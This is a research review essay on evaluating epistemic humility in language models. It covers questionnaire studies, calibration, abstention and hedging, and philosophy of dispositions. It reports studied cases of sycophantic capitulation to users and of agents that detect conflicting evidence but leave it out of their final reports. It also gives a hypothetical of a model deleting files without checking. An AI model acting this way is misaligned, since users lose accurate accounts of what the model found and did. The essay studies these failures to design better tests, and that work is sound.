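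The best-known defense of personality tests for models is *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* by Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023). They gave 18 models two Big Five questionnaires under 1,250 variations of the prompt, which included short biographies, such as one of an animal shelter worker. They checked whether answers to related items agreed, whether the two questionnaires gave similar results, and whether the scores were related to scores on 11 other psychological tests as they are in people. Some models passed these checks under specific prompts, and larger and post-trained models generally did better.

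This doesn't necessarily conflict with the 56-model study. Serapio-García and colleagues mostly tested how consistently one model answers as different people, while Meyer and colleagues compared different models in their default state. A model could convincingly play both an extravert and an introvert without having either trait by default.

The 11 other tests also relied on the model's answers about itself, so they are weak evidence about behavior. The researchers did find that prompting a model to have a particular personality affected the social media posts it wrote. Those posts are behavior rather than self-description, but writing in character is quite different from changing one's mind when the evidence warrants it.

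Balancing forward and reverse items doesn't solve this problem. A model trained to present itself as open-minded could give 5 to every forward item and 1 to every reverse item. Under the formulas, it would get the highest possible trait score and show no bias, even if it never revised a wrong answer.

### Self-description and behavior

In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) compared models' self-descriptions with their behavior. They gave 12 post-trained models a Big Five questionnaire and another on self-regulation, then tested them on risk-taking, social bias, honesty and sycophancy. They ran every test 27 times per model, with different system prompts and sampling settings.

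Two of these tests involve epistemic habits. To test honesty, the researchers compared the model's confidence with its accuracy on factual questions, and checked whether it stated similar confidence when it reviewed its answers. To test sycophancy, they gave the model a moral dilemma, then presented it again with a user's opposing opinion and recorded whether the model changed its answer.

About 24% of the associations between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52% went in the direction that research on people would predict, which is about what we would expect by chance. The largest Qwen model was the only one clearly above chance, with 82% of its associations in the expected direction.

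Han and colleagues also prompted the models to be agreeable, then used regression to test how well various scores predicted whether a model had received that prompt. A coefficient of zero means that the score gives no information. Across three styles of prompt, the coefficient was between 3.6 and 4.4 for self-reported agreeableness, but between −0.05 and 0.32 for sycophancy. The prompts strongly changed how the models described themselves but hardly changed how often they gave in to a user.

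Compared with their base versions, six small post-trained models described themselves as more open and agreeable and less neurotic, and their answers varied less between runs. These questionnaire results alone don't show that post-training gave the models a stable character.

The study may understate the link between self-description and behavior, though. Much of the analysis compares repeated runs of the same model. If a model has a stable trait, its score should barely change between runs, which leaves little variation to predict behavior. Broad traits also predict specific behavior poorly in people, with correlations that rarely exceed 0.20.

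Much of the same team addressed the second problem in a follow-up, *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026). They asked 11 models about their attitudes and intentions towards the specific behavior they were about to test. When the questions and the test were in the same conversation, the average correlation between the models' answers and their behavior was 0.47 for sycophancy and 0.67 for honesty. Big Five scores still predicted almost nothing about how the models behaved.

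When the questions and the test were in separate conversations, the correlation for sycophancy fell to −0.07. The models described themselves similarly in both setups, but their sycophantic behavior in one setup was unrelated to their behavior in the other. This suggests that the questions influenced the behavior they were supposed to predict. An evaluator who asks a model about sycophancy just before testing for it may therefore get a misleading result.

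For honesty, the correlation fell only to 0.53, so models' stated attitudes to confidence had some predictive value even in a new conversation. This is the most encouraging result for self-reports of epistemic habits, but Kocielnik and colleagues call it provisional. Across all the tasks, only two of the 11 models still showed a clearly positive link between self-description and behavior.

In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) avoided both problems with the 2025 study by comparing different models instead of repeated runs and by writing 300 new items about things assistants do, such as hedging, refusing and adding disclaimers. The answers formed five consistent scales. He then had 151 people rate samples of the models' ordinary responses on the same five qualities.

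The average correlation between self-description and human ratings was 0.09. Of the five traits, guardedness, or how cautious a model is, had the most reliable human ratings, yet their correlation with self-description was −0.14. Verbosity had the highest correlation, at 0.40, though with only 25 models that could still be chance. The test responses came from 20 prompts, which may also have given some traits little opportunity to show.

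Using another language model to check the questionnaire could hide the problem. On a scale for how helpfully a model adapts to the user, self-descriptions had a correlation of 0.53 with ratings by language models but only 0.18 with ratings by people. The difference was barely statistically significant, but it is a reason to check the models' ratings against human judgment.

The failure of self-reports doesn't rule out psychometrics. *Machine Psychometrics* (Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin, 2026), a conceptual paper from the company Evolutionairy AI, argues for measuring models' dispositions by how they behave under varied conditions, such as uncertainty and social pressure.

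## How humility varies with wording, speaker and task

Questionnaires mostly record how models describe themselves. Researchers can instead test whether a model is disposed to be humble by changing its situation and observing how it behaves. A contradictory source gives the model a reason to become more or less sure, but a rephrased instruction does not.

A model's stated confidence changes little when researchers reword a prompt, but it changes a good deal depending on who supposedly gave the answer. Agents working on long tasks can detect conflicting evidence without reporting it to the user.

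### Rewording the prompt

*Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) tested ten ways of measuring confidence in 11 language models. Each factual question stayed the same, but the instructions had ten different wordings, such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question". When the model's answer stayed the same, its stated confidence hardly changed, with a standard deviation across wordings of about 0.01 on a set of science questions and 0.02 on PopQA. *Look It Up* (Kale, 2026) also reports, from a check on 100 questions, that the confidence stated by GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was highly consistent when the prompt varied.

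This is only partly good news, because stated confidence also changed little between different answers to the same question. Xia and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question and compared the most common answer with the rarest. If a model answers "Paris" on most attempts and "Lyon" on one, at most one of these is right, so it should usually be less sure of one than the other. But the average difference in stated confidence between the two answers was within 0.03 of the difference between repeats of the same answer on the science questions, and within 0.07 on PopQA. The measure ignores direction, so the model may sometimes have been more confident in the worse answer.

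Steady confidence under rewording does not by itself show that a model is well calibrated, since a model that stated 90% confidence in everything would also be steady. These models were badly overconfident on PopQA, with an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.61.

Xia and colleagues also describe a weakness of AUC that affects much of the evidence on confidence training. Imagine a model that knows how hard each question is but pays no attention to its own answer. Suppose its chance $p$ of being right is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions, and it always states $p$ as its confidence. Confidence then has a density of $2p$ among right answers and $2(1-p)$ among wrong ones. The share of wrong answers with confidence below $p$ is $2p - p^2$, so

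$$\text{AUC} = \int_0^1 2p\,(2p - p^2)\,dp = \frac{4}{3} - \frac{1}{2} = \frac{5}{6} \approx 0.83.$$

That is higher than most of the trained models reached outside their training subjects, and this model's ECE is zero. So when training on one subject improves AUC on another, the model may have learned to recognize hard questions without learning to judge its answers. It could still warn someone asking about a lease that the question is hard, but this ability would not help it choose between two possible answers or notice that a document contradicts its answer.

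Other measures responded more to the particular answer. Asking a model whether its answer was true, and using the probability it gave to "True", raised the figure on PopQA from 0.07 to 0.25. On the science questions, a probe that read the model's activations at the end of the answer scored 0.21, compared with 0.00 for one that read them at the end of the question. This fits the earlier finding that models have information about their errors that they don't use when they state their confidence. However, the rewordings were mild, and the tests included no OpenAI model newer than GPT-4o.

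### Permission to say "I don't know"

Changing the rules for answering has a much larger effect than rewording them. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) asked models PopQA questions, first with a plain prompt and then with an instruction to reply "I don't know" when uncertain. With the instruction, GPT-5 mini answered 29% of the questions, down from 97%. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered 70%, down from nearly all of them, and Llama 3 8B answered only 0.2%.

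The researchers asked for a best guess on every question a model declined, to see what it had withheld. GPT-5 mini had withheld 88% of its wrong answers, but also 53% of its right ones. The difference, about 35 points, measures how well the model chose what to withhold, since a model that declined at random would score zero. So when allowed to decline, GPT-5 mini could partly distinguish its wrong answers from its right ones, but it was far too cautious.

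Zong and colleagues then tried a longer prompt with a request for a confidence rating, five principles (one about respect and humility) and a scoring rule that gave 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for "I don't know". With this prompt, GPT-5 mini answered 56% of the questions. It withheld 64% of its wrong answers and 19% of its right ones, a difference of about 44 points.

Under the announced scores, a model with probability $p$ of being right earns $p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$ on average by answering, which exceeds the 0.4 for not answering only if $p$ is above 0.7. A model that judged its chances correctly and maximized its expected score would be right on at least 70% of the questions it chose to answer. GPT-5 mini was right on 64.5%, so it either overestimated its chances or did not apply the rule strictly.

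For GPT-5 mini, simply ranking answers by stated confidence and withholding the lowest did slightly better than the longer prompt at the same number of answers (48 points). For the other two models, the longer prompt did better. How readily all three models decline to answer depends heavily on the prompt, as it did for Gemma when researchers paraphrased an instruction about confidence thresholds. A result such as "admits ignorance on 71% of hard questions" therefore reflects both the model and the prompt.

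### Persona prompts

Developers can also prompt a model to adopt a persona. *EigenBench* (2025) had language models respond to a range of scenarios and then judge one another's responses against a written set of values. A model's score combines these judgments, giving more weight to judges that the other models rate highly. When the models took on different personas, the persona prompt explained 79% of the variance in scores and the underlying model explained 21%.

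This can be consistent with the Qwen experiment, in which the trained character explained 78.5% of the variation and the prompt explained the rest, because a share of variance depends on how much the chosen prompts and models differ. Suppose the effects of the persona prompts have a standard deviation of 2, those of the models have a standard deviation of 1, and the two add up. The personas then explain 4/(4 + 1), or 80%, of the variance. If the models are instead trained to have sharply different characters, and their effects have a standard deviation of 4, the personas explain only 4/(4 + 16), or 20%. The Qwen experiment is close to this second case because its models were trained to be loving, sarcastic or misaligned.

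So neither figure measures how much of a model's humility comes from training in general. The EigenBench scores also depend on how other language models rate a response. A persona that sounds modest could raise the humility score even if the model were no better at recognizing its errors.

### Who gave the answer

A model's confidence in an answer also depends on whose answer it appears to be. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) showed models a question with an answer and asked how likely the answer was to be right. The answer appeared either as the model's own earlier reply or as one supplied by the user.

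On GSM8K, six open models gave their "own" answers more confidence, by an average of 19.5 percentage points measured by the probability of the word "true" and 10.1 points when the models stated a percentage. On MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions, the gap was between 15.8 and 26.8 points, depending on the method. GPT-5.2 showed the same tendency, with gaps of 7.6 to 22.2 points.

The result on MMLU can't be explained by models having good reason to trust answers they had worked out, because the researchers attributed all four options to the model in turn, including ones it would not have chosen. Only one option could be right, so the four confidence ratings should have added up to 100%. They totaled between 198% and 315% when the options were presented as the model's own, and between 135% and 243% when they were presented as the user's.

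Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest presenting a model's answer as the user's before asking how confident the model is. This lowered ECE in nearly every comparison. On MMLU, though, three quarters of the answers the models rated were wrong by design, so almost anything that lowered their confidence would have lowered ECE. The researchers don't report AUC, which would show whether the change helps a user tell right answers from wrong ones. The two prompts also differed slightly in wording, with one asking about "your answer" and the other about "the answer".

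Their study is unusual in comparing models before and after post-training. On MMLU, post-training raised accuracy by 3.7 points on average, but it also raised the expected calibration error of the models' option probabilities by 13.1 points, and the chat format added another 2.7. Post-trained models were also worse calibrated when researchers asked them about their confidence. But the comparison between "own" and "user" answers covered only post-trained models, so we can't tell whether post-training caused that bias. The other studies that varied wording, speaker or task also tested only post-trained models, so they can show that humility varies but not whether training made it more or less general.

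### Objections from the user

The user in that experiment only supplied an answer and did not argue for it, so a model that overrated its own answers there would not necessarily resist a user who disagrees. The same model can also be sycophantic, because rating an answer and defending it are different tasks. For example, it may state 95% confidence and still back down as soon as the user objects.

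Backing down is sometimes right, so the rate at which a model changes its answers is not very informative. Suppose two models each get 60 of 100 questions right, and a user objects to every answer. Both change 40 answers. The first changes 24 of its right answers and 16 of its wrong ones, which is 40% of each, so it is no more likely to change a wrong answer than a right one. The second changes 6 right answers and 34 wrong ones, or 10% and 85%. Zong and colleagues subtract the percentage of right answers changed from the percentage of wrong answers changed, which gives 0 points for the first model and 75 for the second.

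How a model should respond to an objection also depends on the reason the user gives. If the user only asks "are you sure?", the model should change its answer only if it checks and finds a mistake. If the user quotes the relevant clause of the lease, the model should give that clause weight even if its own reasoning seemed sound. Han and colleagues' sycophancy test can't distinguish these cases because its moral dilemmas have no agreed answer.

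### Hedging without being asked

Most studies of confidence ask the model for a rating. In ordinary use nobody asks for one, so the user has to rely on phrases such as "I think". In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) looked for hedges like these in five open models' answers to 142 factual questions and found none in 75.3% of the wrong answers.

The models hedged more often when they were wrong (24.7%) than when they were right (11.1%). A hedge was a useful warning, since 64.0% of hedged answers were wrong. But 40.2% of answers without a hedge were also wrong, so the lack of one was little reason to trust an answer.

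The AUC of this signal was only 0.56. A short calculation shows why it was so low. If an answer either contains a hedge or doesn't, and ties count as half, then

$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{h_{\text{wrong}} - h_{\text{right}}}{2},$$

where $h$ is the share of answers with a hedge. The figures above give 0.57. (Sadi and colleagues used three levels of certainty, hence the small difference.) If the models had never hedged a right answer, the AUC would still have been only 0.62, because they hedged so few wrong ones.

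Sadi and colleagues also removed a key detail from each question. For example, a question about Geronimo became "Of which tribe was this chief?" A model can't know which chief the user means, so the best response is usually to ask. The models asked for clarification or declined 33.7% of the time. Their error rate on the questions they answered rose from 39.1% to 52.0%, but they hedged their wrong answers about as often as before (27.3% compared with 22.3%, a difference that could be due to chance). They mentioned the missing detail or said what they had assumed in only 27 of 471 answers.

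Some features of the experiment probably reduced hedging. The researchers used a system prompt to tell the models to answer "accurately and concisely", and they turned reasoning off or to its lowest setting. They also counted words like "likely" separately from hedges, so some "unhedged" answers did express a little doubt. Both raters had marked many requests for clarification as wrong answers, and the team later corrected the labels by recoding 247 responses.

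Telling the models who was asking changed their answers in some ways. On 50 safety questions, the models included a caveat in 90.8% of answers to an anonymous user, 94.4% to a self-described physician and 89.6% to a self-described researcher. Neither of the last two rates differed significantly from the anonymous one, so claiming expertise did not make the models drop their warnings. A self-described patient got caveats in 99.2% of answers, but that user also mentioned a new prescription, which may call for more care. On a separate set of medical questions, answers were about 45% longer for a user who stated any of these identities.

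### Answering with a search tool

A model that can search the web has to judge what it finds as well as what it remembers. Kale asked four models 783 questions about facts from before their training cutoffs, with and without a search tool. With search, GPT-5 mini's accuracy rose from 52.3% to 84.6%, but its expected calibration error (ECE) also rose, from 0.10 to 0.27. ECE rose from 0.10 to 0.17 for GPT-5 and from 0.08 to 0.21 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

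Kale concludes that access to search makes the models overconfident. Search may well worsen calibration, but the published figures are weak evidence for it. A model that was 100% confident in every answer would have an ECE equal to its error rate, and overconfidence alone cannot push ECE any higher. GPT-5 got 90.7% of the questions right with search, so overconfidence could account for an ECE of at most 0.09, about half of the reported 0.17. The paper's figures for GPT-5 without search are also inconsistent. One table lists 418 wrong answers, but an accuracy of 75.5% on 783 questions would mean only about 192.

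A second set of 288 questions was about facts that had changed since the models' training, such as who currently holds an office. The models answered between 6% and 13% of these without searching, and none of those answers were right. The missing habit is simple, since a model only has to recognize that its information may be out of date.

### Agents that meet conflicting evidence

In *Accurate but Not Humble*, Sun, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) studied agents faced with conflicting evidence. They evaluated each model together with the software that runs its tools and manages its steps. They divided humility into three behaviors and used another language model to judge two of them from the record of the agent's work.

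The first behavior is identifying the problem, which means naming a specific conflict or missing fact before the final answer. The F1 score falls if the agent misses conflicts or reports them on control questions. The second is trying to solve the problem. The agent must make at least one more tool call, repeat no calls and finish the task. The third is escalating, which means telling the user about a specific disagreement or alternative answer. The researchers calculate the escalation rate only for wrong answers to questions with a conflict.

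In the controlled experiment, the agent received a factual question with two passages that contradicted each other. The control used the same question with two passages that agreed on the right answer, so any large difference must come from the conflict. OpenHands, an open agent program running GPT-5 (GPT-5.2 according to the paper's appendix), got 58.4% of the control questions right but 3.2% of those with a conflict. It told the user about the conflict in 3.3% of its wrong answers. Qwen-Agent did so in 35.0% of its wrong answers with a 9-billion-parameter model and 49.3% with a 27-billion-parameter one.

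The researchers also ran agents on three existing benchmarks of long research tasks. They picked questions on which the model, without tools, had stood by a wrong answer, so that a successful search would contradict that answer. The controls were different questions, on which the model was right or had no firm belief, so differences between the two groups could come from question difficulty.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, gave the clearest example of identifying a conflict without reporting it. On BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find on the web, its F1 score for identifying problems was 90%. It answered 55.2% of the 116 conflict questions correctly but escalated in none of its roughly 50 wrong answers. Some other results rest on very few cases. On the GAIA benchmark, Claude Code answered 9 of 11 conflict questions correctly, so its 50%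 escalation rate means it escalated in one of two wrong answers.

Across agents and benchmarks, escalation was less common where accuracy was higher. The fitted escalation rate falls from about 38% at low accuracy to under 10% at high accuracy. Sun and colleagues suggest that agents learn to guess because training and benchmarks give no credit for admitting doubt. Selection could also contribute, because if a good agent corrects most of the errors it notices, its remaining wrong answers will mostly be ones it didn't notice were wrong.

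The escalation measure is also strict. The judge looks for conflicting claims or alternative answers, and gives no credit for "I don't know", "unable to verify", or a bare name or number. An agent that honestly reported a failed search could therefore score zero. On a deliberately difficult sample of final answers, the judge agreed with the majority of three human annotators 72% of the time, while the annotators agreed with one another 85% of the time.

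### Instructing agents to be humble

Sun and colleagues then added a paragraph to each agent's system prompt, asking it to consider whether the evidence could support another conclusion and to state any remaining uncertainty in its final answer. The table gives some of the results on the conflict questions. MoNaCo is a benchmark of questions that require combining many documents.

| Agent and benchmark | Escalation: before, after | Accuracy: before, after |
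|---|---|---|
| OpenHands (GPT-5), MoNaCo | 1.6%, 60.7% | 30.1%, 23.2% |
| Claude Code, MoNaCo | 13.9%, 60.8% | 8.3%, 3.7% |
| Qwen-Agent (9B), MoNaCo | 16.7%, 44.9% | 26.9%, 25.9% |
| OpenHands (GPT-5), BrowseComp | about 3%, 30.8% | 29.4%, 23.5% |
| Claude Code, BrowseComp | 0.0%, 3.9% | 55.2%, 56.0% |

Most agents escalated more often and became less accurate. The researchers did not test whether the changes between the two prompts were statistically significant, and some of the drops in accuracy are small. The increases in escalation on MoNaCo are large enough to show that these models can report a conflict when asked. They mostly didn't without the instruction, which suggests that they lack the habit more than the ability.

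The instruction's effect also varied with the task. With the same model, software and wording, it raised Claude Code's escalation rate to 60.8% on MoNaCo but to only 3.9% on BrowseComp. If the instruction had made the agent generally readier to report doubt, we would expect a clear effect on both.

Without an escalation rate for right answers, we don't know whether the agents became selective or just added a note about conflicting sources to most answers.

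The design also can't separate the model's effect from that of the software around it. Of the four agent programs, only Qwen-Agent ran with more than one model, and no model ran in more than one program. When Claude Code left a conflict out of its final answer, Claude Sonnet 4.6 may have lacked the habit of reporting it, or the software may have encouraged a short answer. The agent-email test had already suggested that a trained character weakens when a model works as an agent, but it used the same models in both settings. Researchers would have to run Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 in both Claude Code and OpenHands to learn whether the model is responsible for such omissions.

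## Tests that would separate a disposition from surface behavior

A missing disposition can look the same as a blocked one. Philosophers have long debated this problem, mostly using examples about fragile glasses and poisons, and these examples help show what a test of humility has to rule out.

### Masks and mimics

On the simplest account of dispositions, a glass is fragile if it would break when struck, and a model is disposed to admit doubt if it would do so whenever it was unsure. Philosophers call this the simple conditional analysis, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) names Ryle, Goodman and Quine among those who endorsed it. If it were right, an evaluator could test for humility just by finding questions on which a model was unsure and counting how often it said so.

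One counterexample, due to Johnston and Bird, is a fragile glass in protective packing. It wouldn't break if struck, but only because the packing masks its fragility. Bird (2004), in *Antidotes all the way down?*, compares such cases to a poison whose victim has taken the antidote. The poison hasn't changed, but the conditions it needs to kill are missing. He also describes an irascible man who thinks anger is a sin and stays quiet when annoyed. Similarly, a system prompt that demands a two-line summary could keep an agent from reporting doubts it would otherwise report.

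A thing can also give the expected response without having the disposition. *Finkish Dispositions* (Lewis 1997) describes a styrofoam dish that makes a distinctive sound when struck. A man who hates styrofoam hears the sound and tears the dish apart. The dish breaks because of the man's temper, not because it is fragile. A model that adds "I may be mistaken" to every answer mimics humility similarly, since the phrase appears whenever the model is unsure but isn't caused by its uncertainty.

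C. B. Martin described a dead electrical wire attached to a device that makes it live whenever a conductor touches it. Anyone who tested the wire would find it live, because the test changes it. Evaluators risk something similar when they ask a model about a behavior just before testing for it. "What personality tests of language models measure" describes an experiment in which such questions seem to have influenced models' sycophancy.

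An evaluator can tell a masked habit from a missing one by removing the suspected mask and changing nothing else. If an agent starts to report conflicts once a length limit is removed, the limit was probably hiding the habit. Adding an instruction to report conflicts is a worse test, because the instruction might produce the reports by itself. The large increases in escalation in "How humility varies with wording, speaker and task" came from an added instruction, so they show that the agents can escalate but little about whether they are disposed to.

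Lewis also argues that a thing's dispositions depend on its intrinsic properties. He imagines Willie, a weak pacifist whose very big brother would hurt anyone who bothered him. The disposition that makes Willie dangerous to bother belongs to his brother. A model could likewise look humble only because the software around it compares sources and inserts a warning when they disagree. A model's trained parameters are the closest thing it has to intrinsic properties, and they stay the same when a developer moves it to different software. Running one model in several agent programs therefore helps to show which habits are its own. A company that will deploy only one fixed agent may not care about this distinction, since the model and software together do have the disposition.

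Some philosophers defend the simple analysis. Choi and Gundersen say that the glass in its packing is not disposed to break when struck, only to break when struck without the packing. Anyone could rescue a claim about a model in the same way, by saying that the model is disposed to admit doubt when unsure, except when the prompt asks for brevity, the subject is law or the model is working as an agent. That might be true, but it would be of little use to someone asking about a lease, because it excludes legal questions.

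Bird shows how such exceptions can ruin an explanation. If we define a poison as something that kills people who have taken no antidote to any poison, we can't use the definition to explain why a snakebite killed someone who had taken an antidote to arsenic. Evaluators can limit the problem by listing the exceptions before they run the test.

### Partial dispositions

A model might admit doubt in most, but not all, of the situations that call for it. It could still have a disposition to admit doubt under Manley and Wasserman's account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also covers. They propose that a thing has a disposition if it would give the response in a suitable proportion of the relevant cases, so one glass can be more fragile than another. A glass in packing still counts as fragile because it would break in most other cases where something struck it.

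It is hard to decide which cases the proportion should cover and how much each should count, because there are infinitely many possible cases and some matter more than others. Evaluators face this problem in practice. Suppose a model admits doubt on 80% of the trivia questions it is unsure about and 20% of the legal ones. It would score 74% on a test of such questions that is 90% trivia and 10% law, and 26% if those shares were reversed. A single rate is therefore hard to interpret without a list of the settings and their weights.

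Schwitzgebel (2000), in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, treats traits and beliefs as clusters of dispositions. A hot-tempered person, for example, responds angrily to small provocations, cools off slowly after a fight and is easily frustrated. No single disposition is necessary or sufficient, and a person who has only some of them may be between having the trait and lacking it. For humility, the cluster might include hedging when unsure, searching before answering, declining to answer when the search fails, and revising in response to evidence. In "Training models to state calibrated confidence", GPT-4.1-mini learned to rate its answers but not to compare questions, so it would be an in-between case.

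Some failures don't count against a disposition. If Joe says nothing about the beer in his fridge because speaking would set off a bomb, he still believes it is there. If he denies having any, and isn't lying or confused about the question, he probably doesn't believe it. Schwitzgebel suggests asking whether a failure is confined to a narrow range of circumstances or makes other failures more likely, though he doubts that this can become a strict rule. On that basis, a model's failure to express doubt doesn't count against a disposition to do so if the test accepts only a single letter, but it does count if it happens whenever the subject is law.

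Schwitzgebel's clusters also include conscious experiences, such as surprise at finding the fridge empty. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) point out in *AI Wellbeing* that, on his view, an AI system without consciousness could at most be a borderline believer. The tests below do not require conscious experience, since they concern only how a model handles uncertainty and what it does as a result.

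### Changing the subject, the format and the correct response

A model's good confidence ratings on medical questions could depend on cues from its training data, such as medical vocabulary or a labelled space for a number. Testing new subjects and new response formats can rule this out, but evaluators should vary the two separately. For example, they could test a model trained to rate its confidence on medical questions with new medical questions and with legal questions. In each subject, the model would rate its confidence in individual answers and, in a separate test, compare its confidence between questions. If it failed only on the legal comparisons, it could handle a new subject or a new format, but not both at once.

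To rule out constant hedging, a test needs both cases where confidence is right and cases where doubt is right. The best cases come in pairs that differ only in the relevant evidence. For example, an evaluator could ask whether a tenant may sublet, once with the full lease and once with the subletting clause replaced by an irrelevant clause of the same length. A humble model should answer the first question plainly and say what is missing in the second. Keeping the length the same prevents a model from passing by hedging whenever the document is short.

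A model could still pass by recognizing hard questions without being able to judge its own answers. A calculation in "How humility varies with wording, speaker and task" shows that this alone can produce an AUC of 0.83. Evaluators can rule it out by having the model rate right and wrong answers to the same question, which holds difficulty constant.

### Doubt that nobody requests

A model that rates its confidence when asked may only be following instructions. Evaluators should also ask questions as an ordinary user would and record whether the answers mention any doubt. They should not ask for short answers, because the model might then leave out doubts it would otherwise mention.

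Brennan and Cheong (2026), in *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents*, recommend scoring an agent's style separately from the substance of its response. They gave seventeen characters to the same underlying model and compared two of them, one skeptical and one earnest. The two sounded very different but gave much the same core advice about a friend's weak novel and a coworker who took credit for the user's work. These are preliminary case studies, but the same distinction applies to humility. A model can open with "I'm no lawyer" and then tell the user to break the lease, so a test of humility should check the advice as well as the tone.

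A model's doubt should also affect what it does. In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, Schwitzgebel discusses people who sincerely say that all races are equally intelligent but act as if they thought otherwise. He regards them as neither clearly having the belief nor clearly lacking it. A model that says it is unsure and then deletes a user's files without checking is in a similar position. If evaluators test only what the model says, they can't rule out that it has merely learned to sound humble.

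A simple scoring rule makes this measurable. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one earns nothing, and a search deducts 0.2 points but raises the chance of a correct answer to 90%. Searching then earns 0.7 points on average, so the model should search whenever its chance of being right without a search is below 70%. A model that always searches would appear uncertain, so the test also needs questions that the model can answer reliably from memory.

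The evaluator should compare the model's searches with its actual errors as well as its stated confidence, since a model can act consistently on confidence that doesn't track its errors. If the test instead lets the model choose between answering and declining, the evaluator should vary the positions of the two options to avoid the response bias described in "What personality tests of language models measure".

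### Pressure and open-mindedness

A habit that disappears at the first objection may be only a weak default. To measure the effect of pressure, evaluators need the same conversation with and without it. Brennan and Cheong recommend this comparison, but they also warn against expecting identical behavior in every situation. Personality psychologists think of stable traits partly as patterns of "if this, then that", so a humble model's response should depend on the user's reason for objecting. For both right and wrong initial answers, a good test would include an objection without a reason, one with a bad reason and one with a good reason.

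*MILLSTONE* (Triedman and Shmatikov, 2025), the best-known benchmark of open-mindedness in language models, doesn't separate a disposition from surface behavior. It uses 107 controversial issues from Encyclopedia Britannica's ProCon website, along with arguments on both sides. Models are asked to take a position with no arguments, with arguments for one side only, with three arguments for one side and one for the other, and with equal numbers for each. The benchmark defines a model as open-minded on an issue if any two sets of arguments lead it to take different positions, whether or not the arguments are good.

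The score counts only changes large enough to reverse the model's usual position. It gives a reversal the most weight, three points, when the model has seen equal numbers of arguments for each side. The weight falls to two points when the ratio is three to one, and to one point when all the arguments are on one side. Switching sides after seeing equal numbers of arguments could be reasonable if one side's were much stronger, but the score doesn't take their strength into account.

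Triedman and Shmatikov say their score measures how easily others can manipulate a model's opinions, and they don't claim that a higher score is better. In one of the more dramatic changes, Llama 3.1 405B opposed the Affordable Care Act every time when it saw only arguments against the law, but only 6.7% of the time when a single argument in favor was added. Since these are matters of opinion, the score can't show whether the model was right to change its position.

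A test of open-mindedness as an epistemic habit would use questions with known answers and arguments of known quality. It would measure how much more the model moves in response to good arguments than to bad ones. If one model moves 40 percentage points for a sound argument and 5 for a worthless one, it scores 35. A model that moves 40 for each scores 0. Both could count as open-minded under MILLSTONE's definition.

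The benchmark also includes an example of behavior that depends on a cue. Claude Opus 4 refused to take a position on gun control 83.3% of the time when the prompt contained no arguments. Its refusals on such issues disappeared once the prompt included arguments, even balanced ones. Opus 4 may have taken the second prompt as a request to judge the arguments, which would make its answer more reasonable. But anyone who had tested only the question without arguments would have concluded that it was disposed to stay neutral.

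### A signal the behavior depends on

Even a model that passes all these tests could be using many separate cues. If one internal signal of likely error drives its hedging, searching and abstaining, removing that signal should reduce all three without making the model less accurate on easy questions. Removing a random signal of the same size should not reduce them. If the hedging stops but the searches continue, the two habits probably depend on different signals. If nothing changes, the model may not use the signal, or may have another way to produce the same behavior.

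*Functional Emotion Without Character* (Zare, 2026) applies to emotion four conditions that Herrmann and Levinstein proposed for deciding whether a model's internal state represents a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity across subjects, and use. Accuracy has no direct equivalent for emotion, because fear is neither true nor false. Confidence is easier to test. A confidence signal should be higher for right answers than for wrong ones, and it should stay the same when someone rewords the question. The same method of reading the signal should work for law and medicine, and changing the signal should change what the model does.

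### A control that behaves the same

Zare also proposes comparing a trained model with one that behaves the same during evaluation for a different reason, such as a prompt or training on cues that reveal the evaluation. Researchers would temporarily disrupt both models' usual behavior, for example by altering their activations, then stop and check whether each model recovers. If both recover in the same way, the test does not distinguish them. Zare reports no data, and the proposal concerns emotional character, but a matched control would work for humility too.

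Zare wants researchers to measure recovery without repeating the original prompt. A model that was humble only because of a prompt would fail this test simply because the prompt was gone, so using it as the control would reveal nothing new. A more informative control would be a model trained to imitate the medical answers of a model rewarded for accurate confidence. Researchers could match the two on accuracy, Brier score, frequency of hedging and answer length, then test both on leases and failed searches. If the rewarded model did better there, the matched features couldn't explain its advantage. If the two did equally well, the imitator might have acquired the same habit, so the result wouldn't show that the habit was superficial.

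If researchers train twenty imitators and keep the one whose scores are closest to the original's, some of the agreement will be due to luck and will disappear on new questions. They should choose the imitator using one set of medical questions and confirm the match on another.

Zare points out that a model's return to normal after a single push is not evidence of a disposition, because any system drifts back when the push ends. Steering also leaves the model's parameters unchanged, so in a fresh conversation the model would behave as it did before. A more revealing test would be to continue the same conversation after the steering stops, with the overconfident answers still in it, and see whether the model corrects them. Recovery is not good in itself, since an overconfident model might return to overconfidence just as reliably.

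### Two methods with the same average

Even a well-chosen set of tests can mislead if researchers report only the average. The table shows how much two imaginary training methods improve a model's Brier score in four settings, only the first of which was used in training.

| Setting | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Medical questions, training format | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| Legal questions, training format | 0.05 | 0 |
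| Medical questions, new format | 0.05 | 0 |
| Agent's report after a search | 0.04 | 0 |

Both methods improve the score by 0.05 on average, but only method A's results support a general habit. Outside the training setting, method A still improves the score by 0.047 on average, while method B has no effect.

A simple statistical model separates the average effect from its unevenness. Let $B_{rs}$ be the Brier score of training run $r$ in setting $s$, and let $x_r$ be 1 if the run used the method and 0 if it was a control. Then

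$$B_{rs} = \mu + \sigma_s - x_r(\tau + \gamma_s) + u_r + e_{rs}.$$

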